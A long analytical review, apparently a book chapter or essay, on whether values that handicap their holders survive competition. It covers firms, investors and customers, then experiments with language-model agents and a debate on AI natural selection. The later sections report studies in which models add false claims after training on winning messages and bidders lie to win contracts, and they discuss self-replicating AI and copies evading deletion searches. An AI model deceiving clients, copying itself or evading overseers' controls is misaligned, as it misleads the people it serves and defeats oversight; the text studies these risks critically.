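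Customers can protect discrimination from competition too. ULearnGo's *Competitive Markets and Discrimination*, a textbook chapter, describes an unprejudiced manager whose customers or workers are prejudiced. Treating everyone fairly might reduce this manager's sales or harm morale. Discrimination is then profitable, and employers who refuse to discriminate are at a competitive disadvantage.

Laws had a similar effect in the American South. Jennifer Roback found in 1986 that streetcar companies often resisted segregating their seating because it was expensive, until governments required it. Such a law, like a fine for breaking an arbitrary norm, removes the advantage an owner would have gained by ignoring the practice.

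Some discrimination has causes other than a costly preference. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic models, separates prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which employers who know little about an applicant rely on what they believe about the applicant's group. Statistical discrimination can be profitable even when it is unfair, so discrimination that persists in a competitive market is weak evidence that a costly preference has survived there.

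### Companies that foundations own

A purpose that survives slow growth can still disappear when the company is sold. Suppose a listed company earns $100 million a year and spends a tenth of it on an orchestra. If investors value companies at 15 times their annual profit after such spending, this one is worth $1.35 billion. A bidder who plans to close the orchestra could pay up to $1.5 billion, and shareholders who do not care about music will accept. The takeover could end the orchestra within months, while slower growth would have taken decades to make the company small beside its rivals.

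Industrial foundations, which are common in northern Europe, block this route. A founder irrevocably gives control of a company to a non-profit body, whose charter usually makes preserving the company its main task. The foundation itself has no owners who could demand dividends or gain from a sale. Bosch and Rolex have owners of this kind.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned firms in Denmark with other Danish companies. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned firms survive beyond age 40, versus 10 percent of the others.

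Part of this gap comes from how such firms arise. Founders often hand their shares to a foundation about 30 years after starting the business, so a firm that fails early never becomes foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had already reached age 30. By age 60, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared, compared with 80 percent of the others. But founders may still have chosen foundation ownership mainly for healthy companies.

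The study also counts a firm as gone if another company absorbs it. A foundation that refuses to sell therefore raises the survival rate even if the business is no stronger. After statistical adjustment, foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge. Thomsen later disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations helped fund the research, under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' freedom.

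These firms probably survive partly because they keep more of their earnings. On average, equity financed 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other firms, so they had less debt to service in a bad year. Dutta and Radner's model of dividend-paying firms predicts this advantage.

Foundation ownership can also slow a company's growth. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) gives two theoretical reasons: board members have less to gain from higher profits, and a foundation that wants to keep control may be unable to raise money by selling shares. Foundation-owned companies have earned accounting profits similar to those of listed companies with ordinary investors, but have grown more slowly. In Germany, however, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that their financial performance was slightly weaker. A foundation-owned company may keep its purpose indefinitely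 while its share of the economy shrinks.

It is less clear that foundation ownership protects purposes other than the company's survival. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned firms managed their finances more cautiously but did not score significantly higher on an index of jobs and wages. Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned firms employed more labour but paid much the same wages and had the same hiring and firing policies. But IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which these firms scored about 8 points higher on ratings of their environmental and social conduct and their governance, while remaining financially competitive. Such ratings depend partly on what companies disclose, so a firm can score well without giving up much profit.

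The protection also depends on the board and the law. In 2002 the trust that controlled the American chocolate company Hershey tried to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees abandoned it after a public outcry. American tax law has long penalised most private foundations that own more than a fifth of a business, which helps explain why foundation-owned companies are rare there.

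### Investors who refuse to hold some shares

Some investors refuse to buy shares in tobacco, gambling or weapons companies. If enough of them do, they can shift wealth towards investors who do not share their aims. Suppose a tobacco share pays $5 a year and would normally sell for $100. If the boycott lowers its price to $80, anyone who buys it earns 6.25 percent a year instead of 5. As these buyers grow richer and buy more, they push the price back up, so avoiding tobacco shares costs less as fewer people do it.

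In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found no extra return after accounting for these companies' tendency to be highly profitable and to invest cautiously. If they are right, an investor who avoids tobacco can do just as well by buying other companies with the same features.

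Even if the higher return is a reward for ignoring the boycott, a narrow exclusion costs little. If the shunned shares make up 2 percent of the market and return 3 percentage points a year more than the rest, an investor who avoids them loses 0.06 points a year. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, has seen effects of similar size. Excluding companies for conduct such as corruption or human rights abuses had raised the return on the fund's share index by about 0.04 points a year, according to the trade publication Portfolio Adviser. Excluding makers of products such as tobacco and certain weapons had lowered it by about 0.10 points, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund’s Returns*.

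The exclusions reduced the fund's return by a net total of 1.6 points between 2006 and 2017. By 2020 the total loss had narrowed to 1.3 points, according to Gulf News' *COVID-19*, because the exclusions had raised returns in the previous two years. If exclusions lower a fund's return from 6 percent a year by 0.06 points, it takes about 1,200 years for the fund to be half the size of an identical one without exclusions. Norway's government plans to spend about 3 percent of its fund each year, which slows the fund's growth fifty times as much as a loss of 0.06 points.

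Shunning more of the market would cost much more. If the shunned shares made up half the market and had the same 3-point advantage, avoiding them would cost 1.5 points a year, and the halving would take about 49 years.

Norway accepted the cost of its fund's ethical exclusions while it was low, but suspended part of the system behind them when the potential cost rose. This happened long before any rival could outgrow the fund. Between 2015 and 2025, the fund excluded 88 companies on the recommendation of its Council on Ethics, according to the council's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. In November 2025, the finance ministry suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies.

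A government committee proposed new ethics rules for the Oil Fund in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that the fund's managers would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund could also invest again in some makers of nuclear weapons in allied countries. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that the committee would allow economic considerations to override ethical ones. The ministry intends to consult the public before parliament considers the proposals.

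The fund has no clients who can move their money elsewhere, so it depends more on political support than on its returns. Responsible Investor's *NBIM takes 1.3% hit for ethical investments* reports that the manager has defended the exclusions by saying they maintain the fund's legitimacy. A private fund manager with the same principles would need clients willing to accept lower returns.

Some investors accept lower returns to support social or environmental goals. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda found that venture capital funds that also pursued such goals returned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary ones. They estimated that investors had knowingly given up 2.5 to 3.7 points. Investors with a public mission or under political pressure gave up more, while those whose legal duties discouraged this gave up less. Funds like these can keep operating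 as long as new money arrives, even though each dollar in them grows more slowly.

### Customers who pay more

An owner does not have to bear the cost of acting on a value if customers will pay it. In *The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay for Socially Responsible Products* (2014), Stephanie Tully and Russell Winer combined the results of more than 80 research papers. On average, 60 percent of people were willing to pay extra for socially responsible products, and the average premium was about 17 percent. But many of these studies asked about hypothetical purchases, so participants did not have to pay the extra amount they said they would.

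Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira observed purchases in 26 American grocery stores. Adding a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for farmers, raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10 percent. When the researchers also raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8 percent, its sales held steady. Raising the price of the cheaper one by 9 percent reduced its sales by 30 percent and its revenue by about 24 percent. A company selling the expensive coffee could therefore pass the cost of helping farmers on to buyers, but one selling the cheaper coffee would have to bear most of it itself.

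Demand protects a value only if buyers can recognise it and care about it. Florian Heeb and colleagues found in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023) that investors would pay for a sustainable investment, but would not pay significantly more for one that did much more good. A firm that does just enough to be labelled sustainable can then charge as much as one that does far more, and keep the money it saves.

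More competition between sellers does not necessarily remove a value that buyers will pay for. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) created a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra for the less harmful product even when sellers faced more competition. The harmful product was much more common when the researchers ran the market in China, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market.

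## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Researchers can watch AI agents compete for many rounds without waiting years for firms to fail. They must then determine whether selection or something else changed the agents. Training can change a single model's weights without a population to select from. A model may also be responding to the wording of its prompt, in which case it would behave the same way without competition.

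### A useless taboo in a foraging game

In the 2018 model of silly rules, group members already knew how to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a useless taboo also helps agents that have to learn everything by trial and error. Their agents were small neural networks that took only coloured pixels as input and learned to do whatever earned them points.

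Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps. From then on, every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. An agent could eat many berries in 100 steps, so it had great difficulty telling which one had harmed it.

Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which normally took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the agent it hit. In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate one in a different colour, and whoever then hit that agent with the beam gained 15 points overall. Other populations had this taboo and a second one, against a harmless berry, with the same penalty. A third set of populations had no taboos.

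The populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. The others soon stopped firing at agents that had broken no taboo, then became better at hitting those that had, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. The order makes sense, because an agent has no reason to avoid a taboo berry until punishment is fairly reliable.

At first, the extra taboo led to more violations and more punishment. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one, even though twice as many colours were forbidden. They were also consistently better at avoiding the poison. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. Groups with the useless taboo earned clearly more points in the third and fourth periods, but had no such advantage by the end. Some groups with only the useful taboo also relapsed into firing at innocent agents, but no groups with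 both taboos did.

The team's later journal paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also reports that the extra taboo raised overall returns. In a summary from January 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. An agent that has eaten a forbidden but harmless berry looks the same as one that has eaten poison, so agents learn the same skill by punishing either. Once they have that skill, more practice helps little, but each correct punishment still lowers the group's total by 20 points, because the offender loses 35 and the punisher gains 15.

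These results come from training, since nobody removed unsuccessful agents or copied successful ones. The game also rewards agents for hitting offenders, so it does not test whether they would punish when doing so left them worse off. The researchers chose the taboos, so the experiment does not show how a useless norm might arise.

The useless taboo was also easy to obey, since it ruled out only one of 24 berry colours. Agents obeyed it to avoid losing 35 points, and nothing suggests that they came to value obeying it. The experiment therefore supports a limited role for arbitrary norms. One that is easy to obey can help a group learn to enforce its useful norms, and the group could drop it afterwards.

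*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses no punishment. Its agents infer a group's rules by watching experienced members, and newcomers maintain the rules as the population changes. The study shows how agents could pass on an arbitrary norm, but because the researchers built in the willingness to comply, it does not explain why an agent under competitive pressure would follow one.

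### Selection on prompts in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that works much like Alchian's example, in which travellers on the road with petrol could keep going whether or not they knew it had any. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

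Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement.

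The agents had no information about how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either, so no agent could have succeeded by planning.

At the start, the average agent lost money at about the same rate in both markets. In the market that fined errors, it got 37 percent of answers right and lost 215 units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, it used about 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round. At either rate, its starting balance would run out in the fifth round.

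Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any change in these populations had to come from the rewriting or from chance. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
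|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When errors were fined, the surviving prompts had come to include phrases such as "Double-check your calculations". When tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included the sentence "Silence is mandatory".

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tends to write prompts that ask for more careful work. If so, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, selection would have worked against this tendency, so the fall from 37 to 10 percent may understate the effect of selection. The gap between the populations in that market and the neutral populations is 57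 points.

Comparison with the neutral condition let the researchers conclude that selection had raised accuracy in the market with fines and lowered both accuracy and token use in the other market. Without that comparison, they might also have credited selection with the higher token use in the market with fines. They could not do so because 443 tokens was not significantly more than 383.

Selection was probably still under way when the experiment ended. Agents charged 100 for an answer and each token cost them 1, so only those that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could make a profit. The average agent in the last round wrote 160, which lost it 60 a round and would eventually have bankrupted it.

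### Traits that nobody pays for

The second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, since a wrong answer earned as much as a right one. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model gets long sums right mainly by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. Among the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from how the model works, not from the markets.

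Token use and accuracy are therefore correlated traits. Biologists use a standard equation to predict how such traits evolve. The change in the average of trait *a* over one generation is

Δ*ā* = *Vβₐ* + *Cβₜ*.

Here *V* is the heritable variation in trait *a*, and *C* is its heritable covariance with another trait *t*. Each *β* measures how strongly selection favours one trait when the other is held constant. If tokens cost money and errors do not, *βₐ* (for accuracy) is zero and *βₜ* (for token use) is negative, so accuracy falls because *C* is positive.

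The same equation shows when selection for a useful skill could also spread a value that puts agents at a disadvantage. Suppose *a* is a taste for music, *t* is skill at trading, and *V* is 1. If selection acts against the taste with a strength of 0.1 and in favour of the skill with a strength of 0.5, the taste spreads as long as *C* is greater than 0.2. If a developer finds a way to train the skill without the taste, *C* falls to zero and the taste starts to decline.

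A value that neither helps nor hurts an agent in competition may still be lost. If it is linked to a trait under selection, it becomes more or less common along with that trait. For example, an owner who rewards agents only for speed might unintentionally get less honest agents, if the fastest ones are those that don't check what they say.

Chance also matters. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the last round descended from one of the 20 founders. An average of 1.3 founding lineages survived in these ten runs, compared with 6.7 in the neutral condition, although researchers replaced about two agents a round in both. If the winning founder's prompt had happened to mention a love of music, that phrase could have spread through the whole population, provided later rewrites kept it, a process biologists call hitchhiking. The same phrase in any of the other 19 prompts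 would have disappeared.

Customers who check answers could protect accuracy, but they would have to check many of them. The accurate agents in the last round wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers. In a market that charged for tokens and fined errors, accuracy would be more profitable only if the average fine per error, counting errors nobody caught, exceeded the price of 283/0.84, or about 337, tokens. If the fine for a caught error were the price of 500 tokens, customers would have to catch at least two thirds of all errors. This calculation assumes that every agent resembles one of those two groups, and a prompt that produced correct answers in fewer tokens would lower the threshold.

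Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their agents never interacted. They also did not test whether the agents cared about accuracy. But the experiment gives clear evidence that competition can remove a trait that nobody set out to remove, even when no agent tries to win.

### Models trained to win an audience

An owner can also retrain a model on whatever sold best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, election candidates and news stories.

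For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 readers with different life stories, and each reader chose one message. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

The table shows results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50 percentage points, because two equal models would each win half of the comparisons.

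| Task and model | Gain | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. One of these posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. But Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so a model does not always need to invent things to win readers.

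Some of the other changes are very small. Llama's rate of false sales pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, which El and Zou report as a 14 percent increase. When they ran the same check three times on the untrained model, the measured rate varied between 1.8 and 2.5 percent, so checker error could explain a difference of this size.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common, but false claims about elections did not increase on average, and encouragement of risky behaviour on social media fell slightly.

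Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, about the same gain as with simulated readers.

It's less clear that the models won by lying. Posts with false content made up 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts. Even if every one of them had beaten its rival, they would have added at most 2.4 points to the win rate, because an average post wins half the time anyway. The actual gain was 7.5 points. By the same reasoning, false pitches can account for at most 1.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Unless the checker missed many false claims, most of the gain came from honest but more persuasive messages.

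Staying honest in these tasks would therefore have reduced performance only slightly, and the models lost some of their honesty largely as a side effect of training. An owner could probably have kept most of the gain by removing false messages before training on the winning ones. El and Zou suggest using checks like theirs during training, though they warn that no set of checks will catch every kind of harm.

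Comparing each model with its untrained version is a good way to isolate the effect of training. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, so they did not encourage the false claims. Only the winning messages became training examples, which is a kind of selection among messages, although no rival models multiplied or disappeared.

The readers could not check anything they read. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to stop making the claim. El and Zou accept that feedback from real customers might reduce the problem.

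### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents can revise their own prompts, so their behaviour may change even if no owner chooses between them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents do this as they competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its true skills, prices and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a contest, a bidder read the result, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its strategy once.

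Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompts neither allowed nor forbade deception, the bidders' average win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent after the rewrite, and the share of their turns containing a false claim rose from 48 to 63 percent.

Before any rewriting, however, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of contests. The rewriting strengthened a tendency that the models already had or that the scenarios encouraged. In the paper's example, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

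The client was also told to check whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and the contest ended before anyone had to deliver, so a lie could help a bidder win without hurting it later. Most real contractors hope to be paid at the end of the job and hired again, so this setup was close to a worst case for honesty.

The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. The client was told to name a winner every time, yet before the rewrite the two bidders together won only 4 to 12 percent of contests, depending on the model. These low starting rates may reflect both the quality of the first bids and how the client handled them.

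In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers advised some bidders not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contest after receiving this advice, but an auditing model still found false claims in about 40 percent of turns. With the advice, Gemini and Kimi, another of the models, made more than five false claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 among bidders without it. Ying and colleagues treat this count as a sign that honest bidders need more elaborate rhetoric. But they define it as a count of deceptive claims, so the experiment never tested a bidder that told only the truth.

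The study also tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contest in the new scenarios when advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent when advised to be honest. If this pattern holds more widely, deception would have an advantage when owners copy successful prompts from one job to another. A bidder can reuse a promise to meet any deadline, but an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do in each job.

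Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once almost everyone uses it. Showing this would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and several generations of copying. They studied individual agents that each rewrote their strategy once, so the study does not show selection, and the models' weights did not change. It also had no control group of bidders that rewrote their strategies without seeing the results. The reported increase in deception could therefore come partly from how the models tend to rewrite prompts, which may also have contributed to the rise in accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition.

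### Generosity as inherited advice

An earlier experiment combined selection with agents that knew they were competing. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each agent began with 10 units. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how generous a recipient had recently been.

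If nobody gave anything, each agent would finish 12 rounds with the 10 units it started with. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720. But an individual agent could do even better by receiving gifts and giving none.

After each game, the richer half of the group survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous. Results varied between groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and in several groups cooperation grew and then collapsed.

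Even with Claude, cooperation took off in only three of five runs. In the first generation, agents gave away 50 to 54 percent of their resources in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This fits the idea that a cooperative norm has to be fairly common before it benefits those who follow it, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

Selection explains some of the change. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the agents that survived were more generous than the rest, which suggests that donors rewarded generosity. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

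The models' own tendencies may explain the rest. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias could make a group more or less generous over time even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to deal with the same problem.

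Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to take resources away from a recipient instead of giving. Claude groups ended up richer with this option, although they used it in only about one encounter in 1,700. Gemini agents used it in one encounter in seven and became much poorer. Punishment can therefore harm a group if its agents use it too freely.

Later work raises doubts about how much such experiments reveal about the agents' own norms. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares language models with simple programs that copy whichever strategy earns more. Success determines how a strategy spreads among the simple programs, but the outcome among language models also depends on the model's biases and the prompt's design.

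*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the results of these experiments follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter sets. A model may also play a well-known game the way textbooks recommend because the game appeared in its training data. The paper notes that language-model agents have even evolved the practice of punishing agents that fail to punish others, but it suggests that this too may mainly confirm what older mathematical models predict.

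In *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, a talk on this research, Vallinder calls the findings initial and asks whether desirable behaviour stays stable as agents learn from each other. The donor game tests whether generosity stays stable when others can see and repay it. The agents had instructions to finish with as many units as possible, so giving was a means to that end.

### Mate choice and attacks

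Competition can take forms other than a struggle to survive. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade, rest or attack each other. Each turn used up some of an agent's food, and agents that ran out died. In one version, eight agents could also propose to reproduce, and the other eight could accept or refuse.

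In the version with mate choice, no agent attacked another in 40 turns. In a version without mate choice, agents made 76 attacks in 60 turns, and 85 when Pasichnyk ran it again. He concludes that sexual selection "eliminates" aggression and suggests that agents avoid attacking potential mates.

A single run with mate choice is too little evidence for this conclusion. The two versions also differed in grid size, and only the one with mate choice let agents send messages. Agents with mate choice also still had to survive. They lost the same amount of food per turn as agents in the other version, and seven of the 19 died before the end.

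The experiment did not select for peaceful behaviour either. Only three offspring were born, and they inherited attributes such as strength and speed, while one unchanged model made every agent's decisions. If mate choice reduced attacks, it did so by changing how the model responded to its situation, and a different model might respond differently.

Pasichnyk also varied how much food agents used each turn. Agents completed 11 or 12 trades when they used 2 units a turn, 29 when they used 5, and 8 when they used 7. Pasichnyk takes this as evidence that moderate pressure is best for cooperation. But at 7 units, the game lasted only 20 turns before all but one agent had died. The agents averaged 0.4 trades per turn in that game, about twice the rate at 2 units and close to the 0.48 at 5 units. In these few runs, severe scarcity seems to have ended cooperation mostly by killing the agents.

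### Planting a costly value

None of these experiments gives some of its agents a goal that earns them nothing and then tracks that goal through generations of competition. *TerraLingua* (2026) has many of the features such a test would need. Its language-model agents need scarce energy, have limited lifespans, can reproduce, and write texts that remain after they die. The project studies how culture accumulates and reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government. Researchers could use a similar world to compare agents that spend energy on useless art with agents that don't.

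A small change to Pilgrim and colleagues' market would provide a simpler test. Half of the founding prompts could say that poems are worth writing for their own sake and ask the agent to add one to every answer. Suppose a poem takes 40 tokens. The poem would add no cost in the market that fines errors, because tokens are free there. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that used 60 tokens on its answer would earn 40 units a round without a poem and nothing with one. The agent that writes poems would never go bankrupt, but nobody would copy it once five other agents were making a profit.

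Rewriting could remove the poems even where they cost nothing. If each rewrite kept the request nine times out of ten, only about 35 percent of lineages would still have it after ten rewrites. A neutral condition, in which the poems cost nothing, would measure this loss. Any further loss where tokens cost money would be due to selection.

Researchers would still have to distinguish an agent's values from its instructions. An agent might write poems only because its prompt tells it to, and stop as soon as someone deletes that line. To test whether agents value poems for their own sake, researchers could train a taste for poems into the model's weights, tell the agents what the poems cost, and let them rewrite their own prompts. Agents with that value should keep writing poems even though they could earn more by stopping.

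## Observations of AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, many people decide which AI systems spread. Developers release models and retire them, firms and households pay for some and cancel others, and hobbyists alter models that anyone can download. Whether a value that puts an AI at a competitive disadvantage survives depends on what these people want from AI and whether they keep control of the choice.

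### Wild or domesticated

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will produce deceptive, power-seeking AI systems even though hardly anyone wants them. In his account, firms have to rely more and more on AI to keep up with their rivals. A firm that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses to commit fraud, so the most successful AI systems will be those that are good at stealing and deceiving undetected.

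*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and uses "selfish" so broadly that it can apply to a system that doesn't want anything. For example, an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish, because people then have less control over AI.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but note that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small variations build up over many generations, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI developers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors. They can also select systems for obedience, much as dog breeders can select for gentleness even when they compete fiercely with each other.

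Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers select animals for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

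Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one unauthorised copy in 10,000 can hide from a monthly search, and each search deletes 90 percent of those that can't. After four searches, about half of the remaining copies can hide.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to escape. For decades, people have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs have not become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can spend money and rent servers.

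The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people select AI systems for different traits. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that a developer may select for docility while platforms select for engagement, criminals for skill at attacks, and markets for speed. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners also bred in many directions at once, and that an AI system bred for a harmful purpose still serves a human purpose, as an addictive cigarette does.

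This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce power-maximisers, but it gives much less reason to expect that values that make agents less competitive will survive. An owner who breeds agents only for profit can delete a taste for music in an afternoon, faster than competition in the wild would remove it. Domestication protects the values that breeders want, so having many breeders helps to the extent that their tastes differ, because one owner may like a value that most others would remove.

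Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments in the journal that published the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. A billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand such failures.

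Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a flawed model can harm more people than a badly bred dog can, because every copy of the model has the same flaw.

Boudry also argues that current models are not deceptive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is too strong, because if a firm keeps whichever sales agent closes the most deals, and false promises close deals, the agent's spread depends on deception. A person would still be choosing the agent, as Boudry's account of domestication allows, but might not know they were selecting for deception.

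### What would settle the dispute

Boudry says that a truly Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. The deceptiveness would have to be heritable and help agents spread in the environment where they operate. Boudry thinks the opposite happens today, because developers who notice deception retrain their models to remove it.

Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They agree that this ability did not evolve, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they do not want regulators to wait for proof. Boudry objects that precaution has drawbacks too, but supports their proposal to ban the release of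 self-replicating agents.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each deployment for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances without human help.
- The copies keep its prompts, memories, tools or other modifications.
- Something introduces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, market success or survival favour some variants over others.
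- It has access to resources outside itself, such as web browsers, cloud servers or robots.

A trading agent whose owner copies it by hand lacks the first property. If the same agent could use its profits to rent servers and start modified copies of itself, it could have all five. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which variants descend from which. Researchers could then test whether variants with a value that hinders their work leave fewer descendants, whoever does the selecting.

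### What safeguards cost

Owners also give something up when they restrict what a model will do. Suppose a developer releases a model with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and an independent tester ranks it above every rival. That would show that a model can lead despite strong safeguards.

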